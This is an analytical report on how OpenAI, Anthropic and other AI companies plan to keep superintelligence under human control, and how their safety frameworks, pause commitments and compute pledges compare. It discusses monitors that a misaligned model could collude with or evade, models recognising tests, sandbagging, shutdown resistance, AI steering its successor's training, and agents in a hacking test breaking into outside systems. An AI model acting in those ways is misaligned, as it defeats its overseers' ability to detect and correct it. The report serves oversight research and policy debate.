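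OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since become more worried about where automation leads. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes a night in 2023 when early results on reasoning models persuaded him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes. According to a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), also called *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki expects AI to be improving itself within a few years, thinks nobody is ready for the consequences, and says that developers have so far mostly steered towards self-improving AI and automated alignment researchers together. The same skills are useful for both, so OpenAI would find it difficult to build an automated alignment researcher without also building the system that researcher is supposed to make safe.

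### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits. They give human empowerment and control as the reason both to keep building AI and to restrict how far superintelligence may surpass people.

Under the proposal, the limit on AI's capability relative to people could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each new threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

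*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reasoning behind the limits, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This adds significantly to OpenAI's earlier plans, because it means solving alignment would not be enough to justify building superintelligence of unlimited ability.

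OpenAI proposes basing the limit on *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen before.

Suppose a phrase has three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The probability of the whole phrase is their product, 1/64. A model choosing at random among four options at each step would also have a 1/64 chance of getting all three tokens right, so the perplexity is 4. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. In general, for *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

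Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the scores OpenAI has disclosed, beginning with a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

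Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques developers use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, so the best way to follow progress is to track perplexity, a measure of how well models predict text. A limit on perplexity would also account for better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that learned to train a stronger model with the same number of chips could stay within a limit on computing power but still break a limit on perplexity.

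Comparing perplexity between companies is harder. Suppose a rival's software splits the same phrase into six shorter tokens, and the rival's model also gives the whole phrase a probability of 1/64. Its perplexity is then 2 instead of 4, although it predicts the phrase no better. Companies could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to test on the same text, and that text could not be in any model's training data. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, so outsiders cannot check the scores.

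Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks.

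OpenAI's own scores show how serious this omission is. Mowshowitz observes that they barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason before answering. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would probably have let GPT-5.2 through. Pretraining has improved quickly since then. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's odd shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text.

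The proposal gives no number for the first limit. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it also names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but a rival can endorse the proposal without changing what it does. Their first test is sensible, though. OpenAI had trouble monitoring Astra, so a rule about monitoring could affect its next model, depending on how strict a standard the companies set.

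### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals with deadlines, so outsiders can see when the company misses one. Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to have AI search them for theft, sabotage and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also wants a system by that date that can investigate cyberattacks by its users with little or no human help. It plans to broadly improve the security of its internal systems by July 2027. It has also promised that by 15 January it will either publish proposals for governments to control the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

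Some of this work has gone faster than Anthropic expected. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated computer networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon, but it had not worked on physical security to match.

The goals fit Anthropic's own forecast less well. The company thinks its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. It expected to have met most of its goals by then, but the July security deadline would fall several months later.

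The roadmap also no longer has a dated goal for alignment. The previous goal concerned keeping Anthropic's model, Claude, in line with its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, saying that it needed to think about which goals were most effective. The company had met much of the goal, but had tested its own arguments for Claude's alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. The research may continue without a dated goal, but this was a bad time to lack one, just before the stage that the roadmap was meant to prepare for.

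For now, Anthropic relies mainly on detecting misaligned behaviour, which it does by assessing its models and monitoring what they do in use. In a part of the roadmap dated February 2026, it argued that these methods were good enough to show that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models was very low, though not negligible.

A clean result is more reassuring when the tests catch more of the misaligned models. Suppose that one model in ten is misaligned and that the tests never flag an aligned one. If the tests catch 80% of misaligned models, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being misaligned. If models get better at recognising tests and the catch rate falls to 20%, that chance rises to about 8%, barely below the original 10%. The company would see the same clean result in both cases, so to learn how often its tests catch misaligned models, it would have to plant some for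 its own testers to find. Anthropic did this as part of testing its arguments.

Anthropic's leaders have concluded that detection and safeguards need more time. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In the November sequel, Amodei wrote that the risks could be very small if developers made the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful execution and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because good results with models that people can still supervise are limited evidence about models they can't.

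### Companies with less of a plan

Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who says it will pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI built to serve people. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reported that he promised to develop safety guardrails alongside the capabilities. Suleyman prefers systems for particular fields, such as medicine, to one with unlimited autonomy. A narrower system should be easier to contain. But Microsoft also sells general-purpose AI, and its customers will probably keep asking for more.

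In a 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta aimed to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to use for their own goals. He acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, but he didn't describe a method for keeping such systems under control.

At xAI's launch in 2023, Musk argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. Even if he is right, such an AI could preserve humanity without leaving people in charge.

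Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI and compared talk of it to religion. That may be a reasonable objection to the term, but it is a poor reason not to prepare, since a system could be dangerously good at hacking even if no one calls it AGI.

Leaders of Chinese companies have been as ambitious as their American rivals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path beyond AGI to a superintelligence that improves itself. Neither company appears to have published a plan comparable to Google DeepMind's for controlling such a system.

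### Using AI to make AI safe

The three most developed plans all rely on AI to help make later AI safe. OpenAI made building an automated alignment researcher a central aim. Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to speed up alignment research, and use AI mainly to judge and monitor other AI. Anthropic wants AI to search its internal records and investigate attacks.

One argument for the assumption is that companies may have no alternative. People cannot read everything that millions of copies of a model produce, and they may not understand the work of a system more capable than them. If AI also speeds up the research that makes models stronger, safety research done at human speed will fall behind.

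Some evidence suggests that AI can do useful safety work. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with outside experts competing for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests ran for weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has not yet published the details, but the margin is large.

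However, an attack on a filter is easy to score because it either gets through or doesn't. In November, models designed AI evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful, which suggests that AI is much weaker at safety work that requires judgement.

The main objection to the assumption is that it is circular. A company needs AI to find out whether AI is trustworthy, but it can rely on the findings only if the AI that produced them is already trustworthy. A misaligned AI could recommend a training method that preserves its aims in the next model, and even an honest AI could pass on a mistake in the same way if it was too subtle for anyone to notice.

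In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very probably have the wrong goals, and they expect it to kill everyone. The institute has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. If they are right about the goals, a company should have the least trust in the most capable AI alignment researcher it could build.

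One reply is that a company can start with a model weak enough for people to check, use it to help check a slightly stronger one, and continue upwards. This is plausible if the steps are small, which is why Shah and colleagues' assumption about sudden jumps matters so much. The approach also requires the company to finish checking at each step before continuing.

Another reply is that people can often check work they couldn't have produced. A computer can verify a proof, and when another model finds an error, a judge can follow the explanation. But some of the most important questions in alignment have no quick test. For example, nobody can test today how a model will behave once it has enough power to ignore its developers.

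A company can also use an AI system without trusting it, by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues recognise that this fails if the monitor is also misaligned and does not report what it sees. Using an older and weaker model as the monitor makes such collusion less likely, but the weaker model will also miss more.

These replies are a good reason to automate much of the safety research that people can check, but they don't justify relying on AI for judgements that nobody can check. AI may also speed up research on making models more capable more than the hardest parts of alignment, because capability research has benchmarks that a computer can score. Automating both could then leave safety further behind than automating neither.

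Anthropic and OpenAI both now want AI to help with research without running the whole process. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and Amodei's proposed speed limit has the same purpose. To let outsiders monitor this, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power.

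### What would make a company stop

Several company leaders have said they would stop development under some circumstances. Altman and Brockman say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. According to Mowshowitz, Pachocki said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary but could not solve the problem alone. Amodei does not think a pause is feasible or desirable at present, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Suleyman said in a Bloomberg interview in December 2025 that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that might escape its control.

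In these statements, none of the companies says what evidence would lead it to stop. Anthropic's roadmap has deadlines but no rule that development must wait if the company misses one. In the summary of their plan, Shah and colleagues explain what a safety case should contain, but they do not commit Google DeepMind to stopping if it can't write a convincing one. The companies' safety frameworks have narrower rules for particular dangerous abilities.

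A company's promise to stop if it loses confidence is least reliable against the danger that most calls for stopping, because the company may not notice that danger. If a misaligned model hid its aims, Anthropic's staff would have no reason to change their minds. OpenAI might surrender control through a series of steps that each looked acceptable at the time.

A more useful promise would tie the decision to a result that outsiders could check. A company might agree not to train a model beyond a stated loss until an outside evaluator had found that the company's monitors caught 99 out of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. Pachocki's proposal has this form. Kaplan describes it as a set of common limits that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. To turn the proposal into a commitment, OpenAI would have to publish the first limit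 and the test for crossing it. It could do this without waiting for its rivals to agree.

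## What do the companies' safety frameworks require?

The companies' safety frameworks are built around if-then rules. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must take certain steps before releasing it or, for the worst dangers, before developing it further. The rules name particular abilities and responses, so outsiders have something to check. OpenAI's rules include an instruction to halt development. Anthropic's original policy included an unconditional promise to do so, which the company withdrew in February 2026.

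### How OpenAI gets from a danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. A danger must meet five criteria for OpenAI to track it. AI must have a plausible route to causing the harm, the ability involved must be measurable, and the outcome must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to put right.

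OpenAI tracks three dangers on this basis: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It used to track persuasion too, but dropped it in April 2025 because the harms did not fit the criteria. It moved nuclear weapons to a list of dangers that it studies but has set no thresholds for. That list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to deliberately underperform on safety tests.

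Some laws now require companies to publish frameworks, and in May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies (OpenAI, 2026). It is a little broader, with risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI therefore again covers a risk close to persuasion, this time to comply with the law.

OpenAI defines two capability thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of threat.

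| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
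| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

The last of these measures would give a late warning. If the pace had to stay at five times the 2024 rate for three months, OpenAI's models would advance by fifteen months' worth of 2024 progress before the measure was met. For an earlier warning, the company would have to rely on recognising a superhuman research agent.

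The next step is testing. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests how much a model can help at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. Some questions cover fixing problems in the laboratory, and some tests check whether the model can order materials online. OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. It runs automated tests first, and for each one it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. It can then run slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts.

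OpenAI treats the results as a minimum of what a model can do. Suppose the warning score is 60% and a model gets 55%. A few months later, somebody builds better software around the same model and it gets 65%. If the company had treated the first score as the most the model could do, it would have cleared a model that was about to pass the warning score.

Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has reached the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. It weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so a score above the warning level is not enough on its own to establish that the model has reached the threshold.

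If the model has reached a threshold, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards work against both malicious users and the model itself. The company might stop malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, or admitting only trusted customers. As for the risk from the model itself, OpenAI might argue that the model can't act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that monitors would catch it in time.

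Most requirements for a High model apply at release, but some start earlier. OpenAI has to protect the model from theft while developing it. If the model is rated High for hacking, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, since such a model might break out of the systems that confine and monitor it.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For all three dangers, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

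That rule is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI writes the standard. The 2025 framework did not contain a standard, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model became Critical. The rule became relevant in practice on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model. OpenAI introduced stricter controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

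In the last step, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for better evidence about the safeguards, or conclude that they are inadequate and propose changes. It tries to make its recommendations as undisruptive as possible. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can reject the group's advice, accept whatever risk remains, or decide without consulting the group. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. Only the board, which oversees these decisions through its Safety and Security Committee, can overrule the chief executive.

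In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally set no required level of assurance. The lack of a required level is the framework's biggest weakness. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but an executive who is 60% sure that the safeguards will hold and one who is 99% sure could both believe they had done that.

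OpenAI was still using the definition of Critical from version 2, the April 2025 text, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September 2026. A revision is coming. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to bring safeguards for training and release together, and said the company needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Until that summer, OpenAI had not monitored every training and test run in which a model could use tools. It expanded the monitoring after agents in a hacking test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework's rules mostly take effect at release, so they are badly suited to dangers that arise earlier.

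### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, had stricter consequences. The company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards for what they could do. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with a basic set at level 2 and another at level 3 for more capable models, such as those that might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them once it better understood such models.

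Anthropic promised to stop if it reached a threshold without the matching safeguards, even if its rivals carried on.

Some early rules were exact. Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months and keep a sixfold safety buffer, so that it would have warning well before a larger model reached a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not always complied. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic methods of getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because nobody could predict it with confidence. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months and removed the fixed buffer.

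Anthropic changed other requirements too. Originally, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. After October 2024, such a model would have triggered only more tests and faster preparation. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3, it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

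Anthropic had an argument for each change. It thought, for example, that people seeking a biological weapon were more likely to get around a model's filters than to steal the model, so a few dishonest employees would make little difference. Over the same period, it also added to its rules, with new thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and for AI that helps state weapons programmes. But Anthropic had found a rule too hard to follow several times and had usually changed the rule, so it was likely to do the same with a harder one.

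### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It made no unconditional promise to follow its recommendations for the industry.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it commits to itself is largest for AI that can automate research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that any developer of such a system be able to argue convincingly that neither a leading state nor the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to do the kind of work described in its roadmap and to publish reports, but it does not guarantee that this will be enough.

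The main reason for the change was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Anthropic added that some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a RAND report that describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time AI reached those levels, but they had moved slowly.

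It had also proved hard to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either, because making a weapon takes much more than passing a test. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

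Anthropic had run into the same trouble with AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, an ability that was one of the company's thresholds. It admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

Another argument for milder consequences is that if declaring a threshold reached means halting a company's main project, everyone involved has a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. They usually can, because the evidence is so ambiguous. Anthropic described a related temptation to keep the old structure and define the level 4 and 5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

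Events later in 2026 give this argument mixed support. Even under the milder rules, Anthropic's public statement in August was more modest than its private estimate, but in November the company declared that the threshold had been met. Under the old policy, that declaration would have been much more burdensome, and the company may well not have made it so soon.

### When Anthropic must still delay

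Two conditional duties to delay replaced the old promise. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

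The other applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must then match their overall level of protection and delay until it does. If a single rival has introduced a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it but does not have to delay.

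Neither duty to delay applies in a close race against even one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic was worried about when it made the change. Neither duty applies when Anthropic can't tell whether the conditions for it are met, and the company expects to lack the necessary information in many cases. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but it is not required to.

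A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic defines doubling progress as making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling progress means achieving an 81-fold gain in one year rather than an 18-fold one. That requires much more than doubling each researcher's productivity.

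Version 3.4, from July 2026, also clarified that the threshold depends on the overall pace of progress. If a chip shortage would have halved that pace but AI doubled it, the pace would stay the same, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as met even though the research now depended heavily on AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is weaker evidence of that. This reasoning is fair, but it means a company could hand most of its research to AI in a slow year without reaching the threshold. A separate part of the policy covers AI that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work.

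OpenAI's equivalent threshold is five times the 2024 pace, so the two companies could respond very differently to the same event. The near-doubling that METR found at Anthropic is roughly at Anthropic's threshold but would be far below OpenAI's threshold for a Critical model. Now that Anthropic considers its threshold met, whether it has to delay depends largely on what it believes about its competitors.

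### Reports in place of fixed rules

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has relied more on explaining its decisions than on binding itself in advance. It must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers any internal models posing significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If it finds that it is using a much riskier model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

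Each report must describe the dangers, the evidence about what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. It must also estimate the risk that remains and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic has to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if its contribution looks small next to that of rival models.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and any plans that follow from it. If Anthropic's case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must then also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. This stricter procedure is one of the better parts of the new policy, because a company can easily excuse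 its own actions by telling itself that others would do the same.

Outside review is compulsory if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and publish their criticisms, including of the redactions, although a review requested by the trust may be private. But Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers and the board at about the same time, after the chief executive has approved it, and gives the reviewers 30 days to comment. Their review may therefore appear after the decision it concerns, and they can't reverse that decision.

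Later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 also narrowed internal access to the complete report, which now has to go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, who still receive a version with few redactions. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

### How the frameworks compare

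The table sets Anthropic's policy beside OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
| Internal use | Safeguards required for Critical models, and before large-scale use of models rated High for hacking | Covered by risk reports if the model poses significantly greater risks |
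| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust in some cases |
| Outside review | When OpenAI thinks it is warranted and suitable testers are available | Required for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or if the trust asks |
| Duty to pause | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or less careful than rivals who are all careful |

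OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for hacking, a danger for which Anthropic has no threshold. OpenAI treats misalignment mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. A model unusually good at deceiving its developers would not reach an OpenAI threshold unless it was also good at hacking, biology or AI research.

Outside review at OpenAI has gone further than its framework requires. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

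The frameworks that other companies published in 2025 varied widely. In February, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. The same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attack, if Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" might exempt a model no more dangerous than a rival's. Google DeepMind warned that following its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and in September it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Numerical standards are easy to check but can still be very lenient. Under the one xAI set in August, it could release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

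### What a company may do when a rival is careless

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may also lower its requirements for a danger if a competitor releases a model that is High or Critical for that danger and lacks comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

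OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can show that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about where its rivals stand. Most of the time nobody knows what the rivals are doing, so OpenAI must keep its safeguards and Anthropic has no duty to delay.

On paper, this makes OpenAI's rule stronger. Its flaw is that being more careful than the most careless developer may take very little. Suppose a rival's filters stop 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 90%. OpenAI could weaken its filters to stop only 30% and still be more careful than its rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether the company had met it.

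Anthropic's conditions encourage companies to be open about their safeguards. If several other companies could prove that they were careful, Anthropic would have to match them, and if those companies adopted the same clause, they would all have the same duty. But a single company that refused to provide evidence could release the rest from it.

### Was the promise ever a constraint?

When Anthropic replaced the old policy, it judged that the policy had successfully pushed the company to develop safeguards. To meet level 3, its staff developed increasingly accurate filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and the company put the safeguards into use in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. Anthropic also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and with influencing early laws.

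OpenAI, a competitor, gave some support to that last claim in 2025, when it noted that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled those in Anthropic's updated policy. It had also drawn on Meta's framework for its five criteria. So companies do copy one another's safety procedures, but this doesn't show that they copy the burdensome parts.

Anthropic says its policy failed to create agreement about the risks. The company had expected that reaching a threshold would give it strong evidence to show governments and rivals. In practice, it took precautions because it was unsure, and no one else found that uncertainty a convincing reason to act.

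The case against Anthropic is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, since it needs no promise to do what is easy. Under the old policy, Anthropic added filters and improved security, which it could do without much sacrifice. When it seemed that the policy might require Anthropic to fall behind its rivals, the company rewrote it. If Anthropic was always going to do this, the promise never constrained anything important, and its staff, the public and lawmakers gave it credit for a commitment it would not keep.

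In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy before the promise fell due, rather than reaching a threshold without safeguards and carrying on. But the margin was small. That same month, the company had said it was struggling to rule out having reached one of its research thresholds. Nine months later, it said it had met the threshold that replaced another of them.

A better reply is that keeping the promise to pause could have done harm. If a pause would have left the lead to less careful companies, a company that cared about the total risk should not have paused, and it was more honest to say so in advance. This argument has some force, but Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and it included no exception for them. Either it had not thought the matter through or, as its own account suggests, it expected governments to step in.

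Anthropic might also point out that its non-binding goals have produced results. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, its archive of former goals, records that it finished the automated system for attacking its own filters on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after giving itself only moderate odds of success. The early finish is evidence that a public deadline can motivate a company when the work is technical and the result is useful to it, but much weaker evidence that a non-binding goal would lead the company to give up a launch.

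On balance, the critics are right about the pause but wrong about the policy as a whole. Anthropic says the old rules made it build safeguards sooner, but there is no evidence that they would have made it pause.

The same doubt applies to every rule that a company can rewrite. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the trust, and a new version can take effect the day the company publishes it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on any change and the company's leaders decide. Either company could make its rules harder to abandon by promising to announce any weaker version six months before it takes effect. The company could still drop a commitment to pause, but it would have to announce the change well before the pause was due.

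## Have staff, computing power and testing followed the promises?

The companies have been better at keeping promises to publish documents than promises to commit staff or chips. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power for research on controlling superintelligence, but people familiar with the team that led the work say the team never got close to that much. Anthropic moved researchers into safety work in November 2026, but outsiders cannot yet tell how much difference this has made.

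### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find a way to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Two senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, led the team.

Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff, about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had received far less than the promised share. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, but these people said executives routinely turned down the team's requests.

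The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and the attempt failed. One said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the majority are right, the team's supply of chips depended more on Sutskever's standing in the company than on the public promise.

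It is hard to say what would have counted as keeping the promise. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team should get 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count alignment work elsewhere in the company. The four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI could probably argue that it has not broken its word. Still, a company that meant to keep the promise would have had little reason to repeatedly refuse the team's requests.

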